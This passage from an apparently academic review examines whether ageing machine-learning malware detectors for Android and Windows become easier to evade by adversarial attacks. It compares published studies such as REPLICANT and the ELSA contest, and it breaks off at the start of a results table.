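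Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, found similar signs when they studied the same combination in systems that use machine learning to detect network intrusions. The changes they tested lowered detection under drift, but some backfired on the attacker. They regard the question as open.

### A stronger attack on newer malware

McFadden and colleagues wanted to show that their attack, REPLICANT, was better than earlier ones. They broke the results down by the age of the malware as an additional check, not to find out whether old detectors are easier to evade. Their study avoids several of the problems in the *KronoDroid* experiments.

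REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. It trains on a surrogate to learn a general strategy for choosing changes and deciding when to query the detector. It then applies that strategy to a target it did not train on. The target returns only verdicts, and the attack is limited to twenty queries per malware sample. It changes each sample only by adding code fragments from real benign apps.

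The Hypercube dataset comes from *Beyond the TESSERACT* and contains 224,965 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. All the apps come from one market and are dated by publication, which removes the concern that differences between years reflect changes in how the apps were collected.

McFadden and colleagues trained seven kinds of detector, including DREBIN, SecSVM, a random forest and several neural networks, on three feature sets. The first was DREBIN's, cut down to 10,000 features. The second has 11,912 features and groups API calls that do similar things, and the third has only 379 features. They trained each detector on apps from either 2021 or 2022, using half of the year's apps for surrogates and the other half for targets. This gave 42 surrogates and 42 targets. They paired every surrogate with every target, making 1,764 pairs, and repeated this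 with ten random seeds.

They also ran four other attacks under the same conditions. APG is the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which was designed for an attacker who knows the whole detector. AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid were designed for attackers who can see the detector's scores. The last attack chose its changes and the timing of its queries at random. The table gives the average success rate of each attack by the age of the malware:

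| Malware's age relative to the training data | REPLICANT (%) | APG (%) | AdvDroidZero (%) | EvadeDroid (%) | Random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | 70.0 | 53.4 | 49.7 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| One year newer | 78.7 | 65.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 | 58.9 |
| Two years newer | 89.4 | 82.8 | 77.5 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| Three years newer | 95.4 | 91.9 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 87.6 |

All five attacks succeeded more often with each additional year between the training data and the malware. REPLICANT failed on 30% of the malware from the training year but on less than 5% of malware three years newer. The random attack improved by even more percentage points, partly because its success rate started lower. On malware two years newer than the training data it succeeded 77.1% of the time, more often than REPLICANT did on malware from the training year. I think this is the most striking result in favour of the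 view, because the random attack has no strategy that could have suited newer malware better, so something about the detectors, or about the malware they still caught, had made evasion easier.

McFadden and colleagues' choice of test malware makes the result more convincing. For each set of features, they attacked only samples that all seven detectors had caught, so malware that an ageing detector misses even without an attack can't count as a success for the attacker. In RobustDrop, such malware adds to the loss.

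The success rate was lowest in the same-year tests, even though the attacker had an advantage there that it lacked in later tests. The malware came from the half of the year's apps set aside for surrogates, so in half of the combinations the surrogate had trained on the samples under attack.

The surrogate's training year made little difference, at least when it was only one year from the target's. When surrogate and target were the same kind of detector and used the same features, REPLICANT succeeded 96.6% of the time whether their training years were the same or different. The outcome did change with how much newer the malware was than the target's training data.

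### How far the result can be trusted

Requiring all seven detectors to catch a sample also leaves fewer samples to attack each year. Detectors trained on 2021 data missed 35.6% of unseen malware from that year, 63.8% from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. All seven can therefore have caught at most about 5% of the 2024 samples, which is fewer than 300 if malware is spread evenly over the four years.

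Those few samples could come from a handful of families that are easy to disguise. In that case, the success rate would rise because the mix of malware had changed, and the same malware would be just as easy to hide from a new detector. McFadden and colleagues don't break the results down by family, so this remains possible.

The three-year figures also come from a single training year. Hypercube has no apps from 2025, so only the detectors trained on 2021 could be tested on malware three years newer. The first three rows of the table average both training years and show the same rise, so the trend doesn't depend on the last row. However, the exact size of the final step might depend on having only one training year.

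It is also unclear how many of the altered apps would work, because McFadden and colleagues didn't rebuild every app and they took their code fragments from earlier attacks of the kind that Scano and colleagues criticised. Broken apps could explain the upward trend only if the fragments broke newer malware more often than older malware, and nobody has reported that.

The results also depend on how malware is labelled. Hypercube labels an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flag it. McFadden and colleagues repeated the experiments with a threshold of four, which excludes the more doubtful cases. The detectors trained on 2021 data then missed 46.9% of the 2022 malware instead of 63.8%. Yet REPLICANT's average success on malware one year newer than the training data rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. McFadden and colleagues attribute this increase to better surrogates and to a larger test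 set, since the detectors agreed on more samples.

Detectors that recognise more malware can therefore be easier to evade. This shows that missed malware and successful attacks don't have to rise together, and that changing the labels can shift the attack success rate by about as much as a year or two of ageing. It doesn't contradict the trend by age, because each version of the dataset had its own surrogates and test samples.

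### Why age might help the attacker

Sabbah and colleagues suggest that drift leaves samples closer to the detector's boundary. A detector may still classify a newer app correctly but by a smaller margin, so a few changes are enough to push it across. This would explain why accuracy under attack can fall faster than ordinary accuracy, which doesn't change when an app moves towards the boundary without crossing it.

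The idea makes sense for detectors that add up evidence, because newer malware may contain fewer of the features they learned to associate with malware. Smaller margins could also explain why the random attack improved rapidly in McFadden and colleagues' experiments, since even badly chosen changes can succeed when the margin is small.

Sabbah and colleagues also mention the possibility that drift alters how closely the directions of change that work on the surrogate match those that work on the target. An attack could then succeed more often even if the margins stayed the same.

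They offer these as plausible explanations but didn't test them. They report no margins for any year, so their results can't show whether the apps that the detectors still classified correctly had moved closer to the boundary. McFadden and colleagues don't report margins by year either. They treat drift as a nuisance that "would otherwise inflate" the success rate, so their main tests use malware only one year newer than the training data.

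A fairly simple test could show whether age helps the attacker only by shrinking margins. Researchers could record the margin of every detected malware sample before attacking it, then compare the attack's success rate on new and old samples with the same margin. If smaller margins are the whole explanation, the success rate at a given margin should stay about the same from year to year. If it still rises, something else must also be helping the attacker.

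## The view that ageing and evasion are separate weaknesses

A detector can age well and still be easy to evade, or the reverse. On this view the two weaknesses have different causes, so a developer who fixes one should not expect the other to improve. McFadden and colleagues call adaptation to drift and resistance to attack "largely orthogonal". They found that regular retraining restored much of their detectors' accuracy but little of their resistance. Sotgiu and colleagues also treated the two as distinct problems, giving each its own track in the ELSA contest.

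The evidence for separate weaknesses doesn't directly contradict the view that ageing makes evasion easier. That view is about how one detector changes over the years, while most of the evidence compares different detectors, or the same detector before and after a repair. Every detector could become easier to evade as it ages, even if the ones that age most slowly are the easiest to evade.

### Good at one, bad at the other

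ELSA's drift track used unaltered apps. Entrants trained on the same apps as in the attack tracks, then ran their detectors on four test sets covering 2020 to 2022. Each set had 25,000 apps, a tenth of them malware. The score was the AUT of F1 across the four sets. The table puts the results that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report next to the same detectors' performance against the largest feature-space attack:

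| Detector | AUT in the drift track | Malware caught after 100 feature changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.7927 | 0.0 |
| DeepTrust | 0.7819 | 19.9 |
| SecSVM | 0.7705 | 5.4 |
| SVM-CB | 0.7597 | 2.3 |
| C-PCT | 0.6155 | 0.2 |

DREBIN has the highest AUT, but it caught nothing under attack. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* introduced SVM-CB, a version of DREBIN meant to age more slowly. SVM-CB limits the weights of features whose changing frequency did most to lower malware's scores during the training period. It aged more slowly than DREBIN in that paper's tests on apps from 2014 to 2016, but not in the tests reported here.

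The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, which would fit separate weaknesses, but only because DREBIN is included. The other four detectors come in the same order in both columns, as they would if ageing and evasion had a common cause. Five detectors are too few to show whether the weaknesses are separate, and the order under attack also depends on the attack. C-PCT has by far the lowest AUT but came second when the attacker had to alter real apps.

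DREBIN's lead over DeepTrust is also small enough that something other than ageing could explain it. On the unaltered apps of the attack tracks, which come from the same years, DREBIN wrongly flagged 0.36% of benign apps and DeepTrust 0.98%. With nine benign apps for every malicious one, those rates give DREBIN an F1 of about 0.86 and DeepTrust about 0.84, even though DeepTrust caught slightly more malware. A detector that starts with a higher F1 can therefore get a higher AUT without declining more slowly. The published scores also have no margins of error.

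The results show that detectors with very similar performance under drift can differ greatly under attack. DREBIN, SecSVM and DeepTrust are within about 0.02 of each other in AUT, but after 100 changes they caught 0%, 5% and 20% of the malware, respectively. The results do not establish that DREBIN resists ageing better than DeepTrust.

### Why the two can come apart

In a linear detector, drift and attack act on the same weights in different ways. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* breaks the effect of drift down by feature. Over any period,

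change in malware's average score = the sum, over all strings s, of w(s) × the change in the share of malware that contains s

An attacker who adds a string to one sample changes that sample's score by the string's full weight. Suppose a string has a weight of −0.7, and the share of malware containing it rises from 1% to 3% in a year. This drift lowers the average malware score by 0.014. Adding the string to a sample lowers that sample's score by 0.7, fifty times as much.

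A detector can assign strongly negative weights to a few strings that malware rarely contains. These weights may therefore do little harm for years, but they make the detector very easy to evade once somebody adds the strings deliberately. Spreading the weights more evenly, as SecSVM does, removes the attacker's best options, but it may hardly affect ageing if natural changes in malware seldom involve those strings.

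Ageing and evasion are only partly separate weaknesses, because both use up the same margin. Two detectors with very different worst weights could both become easier to evade as malware's margins shrink.

### What adversarial training did to ageing

If ageing and evasion had a common cause, training a detector to resist attacks should also slow its ageing. McFadden and colleagues' experiments allow a check. They hardened seven detectors over fifteen rounds of adversarial training, using a version of REPLICANT with full access to the detector. They then measured F1 on unaltered apps, in the first month after training and as an average over three years:

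| Detector | First-month F1, before → after | Three-year average F1, before → after | Attack success after hardening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, as in DREBIN | 81.7 → 73.7 | 25.8 → 25.0 | 9.8 |
| SecSVM | 78.7 → 60.8 | 24.7 → 32.2 | 8.9 |
| Random forest | 83.3 → 81.8 | 23.5 → 31.8 | 1.9 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 → 80.1 | 24.7 → 29.0 | 7.2 |
| RAMDA | 80.9 → 79.6 | 23.9 → 28.5 | 16.0 |
| HCC | 82.3 → 81.7 | 28.6 → 26.3 | 18.2 |
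| DRMD | 76.8 → 65.9 | 36.0 → 33.8 | 7.6 |
| Mean | 80.4 → 74.8 | 26.7 → 29.5 | 9.9 |

The last four detectors are neural networks. On average, hardening lowered F1 by 5.6 points at the start and raised it by 2.8 points over three years. The long-term average rose for four detectors and fell for the other three.

This is weak evidence of a common cause. All seven detectors became much harder to evade, but three of them aged slightly worse. Even the improved average of 29.5 is very low, so whatever makes these detectors age remained after most of their vulnerability to the attack had gone.

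Adversarial training could also slow ageing without any common cause. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the altered samples help by giving the detector more varied malware to learn from. Alternatively, the extra samples, which are all malware, might make the detector more likely to flag apps in general. An ageing detector's errors are mostly missed malware, so a detector that flags more apps could do worse at first, when false alarms matter more, and better later. SecSVM's results fit this pattern well, but F1 can't confirm it because it combines missed malware and false alarms in one score.

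McFadden and colleagues also hardened the same detectors with an older attack, APG. REPLICANT still evaded the APG-hardened linear SVM 99.9% of the time, against 9.8% for the version hardened with REPLICANT. Yet the two versions aged almost equally, with three-year averages of 25.7 for the APG-hardened version and 25.0 for the REPLICANT-hardened one.

The random forest is a counterexample, because the version that better resisted evasion also aged better. REPLICANT evaded the APG-hardened version 77.4% of the time and the REPLICANT-hardened version 1.9% of the time. On ageing, the REPLICANT-hardened version averaged 31.8 and the APG-hardened version 25.0. Any link between the two weaknesses may therefore depend on the kind of detector.

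### An old surrogate and an old target

Attackers' information can also be out of date, because their surrogate may be trained on data from a different year than the target. But REPLICANT succeeded 96.6% of the time against an otherwise matching target, whether or not the training years matched.

The experiment varied the time gap between the attacker's surrogate and the target, so it doesn't show that time has no effect on evasion. For example, if malware from 2022 is used to attack a target trained on apps from 2021, the surrogate might come from either year, but the malware is one year newer than the target's training data in both cases. The claim that ageing detectors are easier to evade is about the gap between target and malware, and success did rise when McFadden and colleagues widened that gap.

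*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* always used a surrogate and target trained on data from the same year, so its results don't conflict with the finding about surrogates either.

A success rate of 96.6% is so close to the maximum that it could hide a small effect of the surrogate's age. McFadden and colleagues also ran a weaker version of the attack, in which they altered the malware until it evaded the surrogate, then gave it to the target without further changes. This succeeded 59.4% of the time whether the training years matched or differed, so a ceiling probably doesn't explain the lack of a difference. Other differences between surrogate and target mattered much more. REPLICANT's success fell to 87.4% when the two were different kinds of detector and to 78.8% when they used different features.

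Two detectors trained a year apart therefore seem to have similar weak points. These appear to come more from the detector's design and features than from one year's apps, which gives some indirect support to the view that ageing and evasion are separate weaknesses. But the training years were only 2021 and 2022, and a surrogate five years out of date might do worse.

### A stronger attack on the same malware

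Resistance can also disappear while the data stays the same. McFadden and colleagues showed this in an experiment on what they call capability drift, a change in what the attacker can do rather than concept drift in the usual sense. They hardened detectors against attacks that used half of their collection of benign code fragments. They then attacked these detectors six times, starting with the same half and adding another tenth of the whole collection each time.

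The attack succeeded 8.7% of the time with half of the fragments and 91.3% of the time with all of them, even though the detectors were no older and the malware was no newer.

An attacker who had the full collection of fragments succeeded only 9.9% of the time when the detectors had trained against all of them too. Most of the resistance was specific to the changes the detectors had seen in training. Hardening with REPLICANT gave better protection than hardening with APG at every stage, but its advantage shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5.

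These figures describe an attacker with full access to the detector, so they are close to a worst case. They also don't rule out an effect of the malware's age. In the tests by malware age, McFadden and colleagues kept the attacker's fragments the same and success still rose, so capability drift can't explain that result. Outside the laboratory, the malware and the fragments might well change together, because attackers can take fragments from benign apps, and new benign apps provide new fragments.

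Research on Windows malware also suggests that resistance to evasion depends heavily on the attack. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied AdvDA, a detector designed to keep up with drift. Each month it learns from 500 newly labelled files and older ones, and its network is trained to represent old and new files in the same way. An attacker with full knowledge of the network evaded it every time in all five months of the test, while a black-box attack that altered real programs succeeded 13% of the time.

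Li and colleagues attribute the black-box attack's low success rate mainly to the detector's design, so adapting to drift is probably not the reason. The detector converts each file to an image and is insensitive to small local changes. The same attack succeeded over 90% of the time against an older detector that reads the file's bytes directly.

Li and colleagues then hardened AdvDA against small changes to its input. The best versions lost only 2% to 5% of their detections to changes of the size used in training. When the changes could be four times as large, one of those versions lost 70% of its detections on the same malware. Hardening against one of the two attacks gave no reliable protection from the other. The full-knowledge attack changed the image, not the program, so some of its successes may not correspond to any working file.

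### Malware authors also try to evade detection

One objection to this view is that malware changes partly because its developers want to avoid detection. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) treats this as the main cause of concept drift in malware. Developers make money by getting past app stores, antivirus companies and users, so they have a reason to keep disguising and reinventing their programs. *Trident* (2026) cites earlier research finding that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and revise them until they go undetected. McFadden and colleagues agree that drift is at least partly linked to evasion.

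Ageing and evasion are therefore linked in practice, even if experimenters can vary them separately. A dated collection of malware includes the results of many past attempts to escape detection. It probably underrepresents the most successful attempts, because researchers usually label programs using antivirus engines, and malware that no engine flags will count as goodware if they collect it at all.

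Malware that evades an antivirus product does not necessarily evade the detector in a given experiment. Nobody in 2015 could have adapted malware to a random forest that researchers trained years later on archived apps. Changes that malware authors made to evade antivirus products affect the later detector only if it shares weaknesses with those products. That may happen fairly often, given how well some attacks carry over from one detector to another.

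Malware also changes for reasons that have little to do with detectors. *Fast & Furious* (2022), a study of about 415,000 Android apps from 2009 to 2018, names two main causes. First, the platform changes, so malware has to stop using functions that Android removes and start using new ones to keep working. Second, trends come and go as malware writers adopt whatever currently helps them infect phones. The second cause includes some evasion, since features connected with text messages repeatedly disappeared and returned while Google restricted access to messaging and attackers looked for ways around the restrictions.

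Nobody knows how much each cause contributes to the drift. *TIF* (2025), which proposes a way to train detectors that age more slowly, describes the causes of malware drift as "largely unobservable" and treats deliberate adaptation as a separate research problem.

The objection can be tested indirectly. If malware drifts mainly through the kind of evasion that researchers simulate, training on simulated attacks should help a detector recognise next month's malware. Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues tested this on Windows files in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), with most of the work done in 2022. They trained a detector on three months of a public dataset, tested it on the following month, and repeated this along the timeline. For comparison, they trained another detector also on samples from the test month, which shows roughly how much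 a perfect prediction of the future would help.

That detector caught about 5 percentage points more malware than an ordinary one in the first months, and over 12 points more in one later month. Adversarial training achieved very little of this gain. The better of two methods gained 1.2 points in two of the months under a strict limit on false alarms, but lost about 0.6 points on average under a looser one. The other method did slightly worse than ordinary training. Both methods had made the detector more resistant to simulated attacks, at least at some settings. Adversarial training also brought no clear gain on a second dataset, from the antivirus company Avast, though weekly retraining left little room for one.

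Bošanský and colleagues had more success with networks that learned how malware families had changed in the past and applied similar changes to current samples. In tests on the 21 families that had changed most, adding these samples to the training data improved detection by up to 10 points on the Avast data. Future changes in malware were therefore partly predictable, and past changes predicted them better than simulated attacks did.

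The result was different for spam. Bošanský and colleagues cite a study in which an ordinary filter's accuracy fell from 97% to 75% over four years, while a filter trained to expect attacks stayed above 95%. Spammers often evade filters by swapping or misspelling words, much as simulated attacks do. The attacks in the malware study made small changes to lists of numbers, whereas real malware authors encrypt and restructure whole programs. More realistic simulated attacks might predict future malware better, so the malware study is evidence against a common cause of ageing and evasion only for the kinds of attack that researchers have tried.

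## The view that the direction of drift decides the effect

Drift can move malware's scores toward a detector's decision boundary or away from it. An attacker needs fewer changes to evade an old detector if newer malware looks more like goodware to it, because the scores lie closer to the boundary, and more changes if newer malware looks more malicious. On this view, a detector's age doesn't determine how easy it is to evade, because two detectors of the same age may have faced drift in opposite directions.

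Drift away from the boundary is easy to overlook because it causes no errors. Chen and colleagues give the example of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that starts writing ten times as much to disk as before. They use the example to make a different point, but a detector that treats heavy writing as suspicious would give the newer ransomware a higher score, and an attacker would have to do more work to disguise it.

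### Ten samples and a limited number of changes

In an invented example, a detector flags every program that scores zero or more. Ten malware samples score 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, and each change an attacker makes to a sample lowers its score by 1. With three changes per sample, the attacker can get the three lowest-scoring samples past the detector, so the success rate is 30%.

Suppose drift lowers all the scores by 2. The detector misses two samples without any attack, and three changes hide three of the remaining eight, or 37.5%. If drift instead raises all the scores by 2, the lowest score is 2.5, and three changes hide only one of the ten samples. The table shows the attack success rate for other numbers of changes.

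| Changes per sample | No drift | Scores 2 lower | Scores 2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 37.5% | 10% |
| 8 | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The difference between downward and upward drift grows from 12.5 percentage points with one change to 40 with eight, then shrinks to 20 with ten and disappears with twelve. Direction matters most at moderate attack strength, because with drift in either direction, a very weak attack hides few samples and a very strong one hides nearly all of them.

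Published experiments have often been near one of these extremes. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, the attack on dynamic features changed so few verdicts that any effect of the drift's direction would have been hard to see. At the other extreme, McFadden and colleagues attacked detectors that had no adversarial training, over three years of apps. The average success rate was 99.9% for an attacker with full knowledge and 93.9% for one without it, which left little room for drift to make evasion easier.

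Whether an attack is of middling strength also depends on the detector. In the ELSA contest, changing 25 features hid almost all the malware that DREBIN had caught, while DeepTrust still detected more than half of what it had caught. An experiment that uses the same edit budget against every detector could therefore find that the direction of drift matters only for some detectors, simply because the budget is too large or too small for the others.

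### Why the spread of scores matters too

The example can be put in a general form. Let G(u) be the share of malware that scores at least u before drift. If drift lowers every score by d and the attacker can lower it by a further a, the detector catches a share G(d) without an attack and G(d + a) under attack. Then

attack success rate = 1 − G(d + a)/G(d)

In the ten-sample example with downward drift, d is 2 and a is 3. G(2) is 0.8 and G(5) is 0.5, which again gives 37.5%. For upward drift, d is negative.

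The result depends on how the scores are distributed, and in the example they are evenly spread. Suppose instead that five of the ten samples score 0.5 and the other five score 9.5. Before drift, three changes hide the five low-scoring samples, for a success rate of 50%. After drift lowers all the scores by 2, the detector misses those five without any changes. The other five now score 7.5, and three changes hide none of them, so the success rate falls to zero even though every score moved towards the benign side.

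In an intermediate case, where the number of samples halves with each extra point of score, the attack would hide the same fraction of detected malware after downward drift as before it. Losses from drift and attack can therefore add, multiply or partly offset each other for the same direction of drift.

Upward drift could also push previously missed malware just over the detector's boundary, where a single change would hide it again. The attack success rate could then rise even though the detector would catch more malware.

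The direction of drift decides what happens to any one sample, since a lower score leaves less for the attacker to do. The success rate for malware as a whole also depends on which samples the detector still catches, and drift changes that too. To predict that rate, researchers would need the whole distribution of scores, not just its average.

### Which way malware has moved

No published study appears to have measured both how malware's scores moved from year to year and how many changes an attacker then needed to evade detection. Researchers have instead inferred the direction of drift from detectors' errors. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* calls the interaction of drift and evasion "insufficiently characterized".

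The errors mostly suggest that scores moved towards the benign side. In the long Android test by Haque and colleagues, LightGBM eventually missed most malware while wrongly flagging less goodware than before. Both would happen if the scores of all apps had shifted in the benign direction. But a new malware family with low scores would also raise the share of missed malware, even if the scores of older families had not changed.

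A similar pattern appears outside malware files. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of the domain names that some malware generates automatically, for example to contact its operators. All three missed many more malicious names as the gap between the training and test years widened.

One reason to expect drift to lower malware's scores is that malware authors try to evade detection. But changes that aren't aimed at any detector would probably lower the scores too, because training chooses weights that give the old malware high scores, and the features that replace the old ones may have little weight. *TIF* studies this kind of change, which attackers make without knowing how the detector works, and found that it was enough to make conventional detectors generalise badly to new malware.

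The way researchers build a dataset can also make drift appear to have a direction. Chen and colleagues tested a detector on EMBER, a public collection of Windows files from 2017 and 2018, and the detector's F1 fell by 17% in early 2018. But EMBER's makers had deliberately included harder-to-detect malware in the 2018 data, so part of the apparent drift came from their choice of samples.

The way samples are selected can fix the direction of drift in advance. In *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, Jurečková and Jureček (2026) used an automated attack to produce "evolved" versions of six Windows malware families and kept only those that evaded a particular detector. Their method for recognising drift was right 92% of the time, but these samples can't show which way real families move, because they were all selected for being classified as benign.

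### Families that arrive and families that change

In the ten-sample example, drift moves every score by the same amount. Real malware comes in families, and the evidence suggests these behave very differently from one another. Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, traced one detector's decline to particular families. Using Android apps from 2014 to 2018, they trained a linear detector with DREBIN's features on the first six months. For each later month, they trained a comparison detector that also included half of that month's apps in its training data, then tested both detectors on the other half. In months when the comparison detector did much better, they checked which families it caught that the original missed.

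Their data contained 177 families, but most of the malware belonged to a few, so they analysed the five largest. Two of these, Dnotua and Airpush, accounted for most of the decline.

Chow and colleagues then trained a separate detector on each family's early samples, together with goodware, and tested it on all five families in later months. For Dnotua, which did not appear in the first six months, they used samples from around month 31 onwards, when it became common.

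| Family | Caught after training on its own early samples (%) | Most caught after training on a different family (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Revmob | 100.0 | 7.1 |
| Dnotua | 98.7 | 1.2 |
| Dowgin | 84.0 | 61.2 |
| Airpush | 51.4 | 19.0 |
| Kuguo | 36.8 | 93.7 |

A detector trained on early Dnotua samples caught nearly all the later ones, so the family hardly changed after it appeared. But detectors trained on the other families classified almost all Dnotua samples as benign from the start.

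The weights partly explain this. A web address belonging to a Google tracking and advertising service appears in 88.6% of Dnotua samples and 39.2% of goodware. On the Dnotua samples that the original detector missed, the address had an average weight of 0.7. In the comparison detectors, which had been trained on Dnotua samples, the average was 41.7. The original detector's features included the address, but its training data gave no basis for treating it as a sign of malware.

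Airpush was in the original training data but still became harder to recognise. A detector trained on early Airpush samples caught only about half of the later ones, and most of the features that mattered for detecting it had changed by month 31.

These two kinds of drift could affect evasion differently even if they reduce the detector's accuracy by the same amount. When a family like Dnotua arrives, the detector misses much more malware, but the scores of the other families don't change. The attack success rate is measured only on detected malware, so it might not change either. When a family like Airpush changes gradually, the samples that the detector still catches may be close to the boundary, so the success rate could rise.

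Kuguo shows that a family can change a lot without looking more benign. A detector trained on early Kuguo samples caught only 36.8% of later ones, which Chow and colleagues take as a sign that the family evolved. Yet a detector trained on early Dowgin samples caught 93.7% of later Kuguo samples, so one trained on both families would probably have continued to catch most of them. The 36.8% result could also mean that the early Kuguo samples were too few or too unusual to train a good detector.

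*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) makes a related argument about network traffic. An altered attack stays close to the original, but a new family of attacks may be far from it. The original plan was to use altered attacks as stand-ins for new ones, but the study tested the two separately, on the same data and detectors. If this argument holds for malware, simulated changes to old samples may represent families like Airpush reasonably well but not families like Dnotua.

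Researchers disagree about which kind of drift matters more. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) names changes within existing families as the main source of drift. Chow and colleagues, however, found that the arrival of one new family had one of the largest effects in the data they analysed. They studied only a linear detector and five families, and they caution that drift found this way may partly reflect how the data was collected.

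Findings on individual families also differ. Haque and colleagues found only ten families that occurred in every year of their data before 2025, and Airpush was among the more stable ones. But *TIF* reports that Airpush's features shifted as Android's functions and the mix of malware changed. Haque and colleagues compared each year's features with the next year's, so small changes could have added up to a large one over several years.

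How stable a family looks also depends on which features are measured. Kamol and colleagues compared twenty families and found that dynamic features changed least from year to year and graph-based features changed most. Yet detectors using dynamic features lost accuracy about as steeply as those using static ones. This may be partly because the stability measure averages the change over all features, whether or not a detector gives them any weight. The measure also has no sign, so the same value could mean movement towards goodware or away from it.

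### Moving goodware and uneven boundaries

Goodware drifts too, which complicates the ten-sample example even if the detector never changes. Chow and colleagues trained another set of comparison detectors on each month's new malware but not its new goodware. These did almost as well as those trained on both, so drift in goodware contributed little to the decline in that dataset.

Drift in goodware could affect evasion even if the malware doesn't drift. If more goodware starts to trigger false alarms, the detector's operator may raise the threshold. This might have been necessary in the 14-month Windows test, where false alarms reached six times the intended rate. Raising the threshold by 2 has the same effect on malware's margins as lowering every malware score by 2, so evasion would become easier.

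New goodware could also make the attacker's additions less effective, because an old detector may give little weight to benign code that became common after its training. Suppose that drift lowers the ten scores by 2, but each change now lowers a score by only 0.5. Three changes then hide one of the eight samples that the detector still catches, or 12.5%, compared with 30% before drift. Evasion is now harder even though the malware has moved towards the benign side.

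McFadden and colleagues reported results by malware age, but the attacker's fragments stayed the same, so the results don't show whether fragments from newer goodware would work better or worse.

The example also assumes that every change lowers the score by the same amount. An attacker who knows a linear detector's weights will use the most effective strings first, so the number of changes needed isn't proportional to the margin. But a lower starting score never makes evasion harder, as long as the same additions are available.

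When a detector's boundary is uneven, an app with a higher score can need fewer changes to evade detection. Suppose a detector made of decision trees gives an app a score of 4 because it contains one feature and lacks another. Adding the missing feature might send the app down a different branch and turn its score negative. Another app might score only 1 but need three added features before its score turns negative. If drift replaced apps like the second with apps like the first, the average score would rise, but evasion would become easier.

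For such detectors, the score does not reliably measure how much work the attacker has to do. The smallest number of permitted changes that gets a sample past the detector would be a better measure, but it is hard to find. Researchers would also need to repeat the search for each year's malware with the same set of permitted changes, because otherwise a rise in success could come from a better attack rather than from drift.

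### Attackers who don't know that the detector has aged

Most experiments assume that attackers know something about the detector or can at least query it. Apruzzese and colleagues studied attackers with neither advantage, who therefore don't know that drift has already weakened the detector. They tested network intrusion detection systems, which look for malicious traffic rather than scan files.

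The researchers took recorded benign and malicious traffic from a large organisation with more than 300 machines. They padded the malicious packets with extra bytes, as a real attacker could, and compared how often detectors caught the padded and original versions. The experiments covered 48 detectors and two periods, one of eight days and one of four years.

Altering the traffic generally lowered the detection rate under drift, but in some cases raised it. This is some evidence that an attack can add to the damage from drift even if the attacker knows nothing about the detector. It does not show that the detector's ageing made the attack more effective, because the main comparison is between altered and unaltered traffic under drift, not between an old detector and a new one.

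Applying the result to malware files would also be risky. Padding changes quantities such as the number of bytes sent, and a traffic detector may treat a larger number as either more or less suspicious. Most attacks on Android detectors choose additions that push the score toward benign, which an attacker with no information can't do reliably.

The ten-sample example suggests one way an attack could backfire. After downward drift, two samples score −1.5 and −0.5, so the detector already misses them. An attacker who doesn't know this will alter them anyway. If a badly chosen change raises the second sample's score by 1, the detector flags malware it would otherwise have missed.

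Such a mistake becomes more likely as drift moves more malware just past the boundary. The attack success rate leaves out these mistakes because it counts only malware that the detector caught before the attack. Comparing detection rates with and without the changes, as Apruzzese and colleagues did, includes them.

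## How much of the lost accuracy is due to the attack

An old detector usually catches a smaller share of altered malware than a new one. Part of that loss comes from more effective attacks if ageing makes evasion easier. But if ageing and evasion are separate weaknesses, the whole loss could be malware that the old detector would have missed even without the alterations. Some published figures are detailed enough to show which explanation fits better.

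### Splitting the loss

For malware alone, the formula in the first section gives detection under attack as detection without an attack times one minus the attack success rate. Let D be the share detected without an attack and s the success rate, with 0 marking the new detector and 1 the old one. The loss under attack then splits into two parts:

D0(1 − s0) − D1(1 − s1) = (D0 − D1)(1 − s0) + D1(s1 − s0)

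The first part is the loss from ageing if the success rate had stayed the same. The second is the loss from a change in the success rate, and it is negative if evasion has become harder. Here is the split for the invented detectors in the first section, which caught 95 of 100 samples when new and 60 when old:

| | Loss under attack | Part from ageing | Part from the change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
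| Losses multiply | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Losses add | 35 | 28 | 7 |
| Losses partly offset | 22 | 28 | −6 |

Ageing causes most or all of the fall in every row, even where evasion has become harder.

The exact split depends on which success rate is applied to the ageing loss. In the second row, using the old detector's success rate gives 24 samples for ageing and 11 for the attack, instead of 28 and 7. Ratios avoid this problem. Detection without an attack fell to 63% of its earlier level, and the share of detections that survive the attack fell to 85% of its earlier level. Multiplying the two gives the overall fall to 54%.

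The attack's success rate can rise even if no particular kind of malware has become easier to disguise. Suppose the new detector's 95 detections consist of 19 samples that the attack can disguise and 76 that it can't. Years later, the old detector still catches 19 of the first kind but only 41 of the second. The success rate has risen from 20% to 32% because the detector now misses more of the resistant malware.

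The same thing can happen when a study also counts goodware. Suppose an attack flips 10% of the correct verdicts on malware and 30% of the correct verdicts on goodware. A new detector that correctly classifies 90 samples of each loses 36 of its 180 correct verdicts, or 20%. An old detector that correctly classifies 40 malware samples and 90 goodware samples loses 31 of 130, or 24%, even though the attack flips the same share of each class.

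### The thirteen-year study

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* gives separate figures for accuracy and attack success, so a rough version of this split is possible. These are its results for FGSM, the main attack, on detectors that nobody updated:

| Device | Features | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate (%) | RobustDrop |
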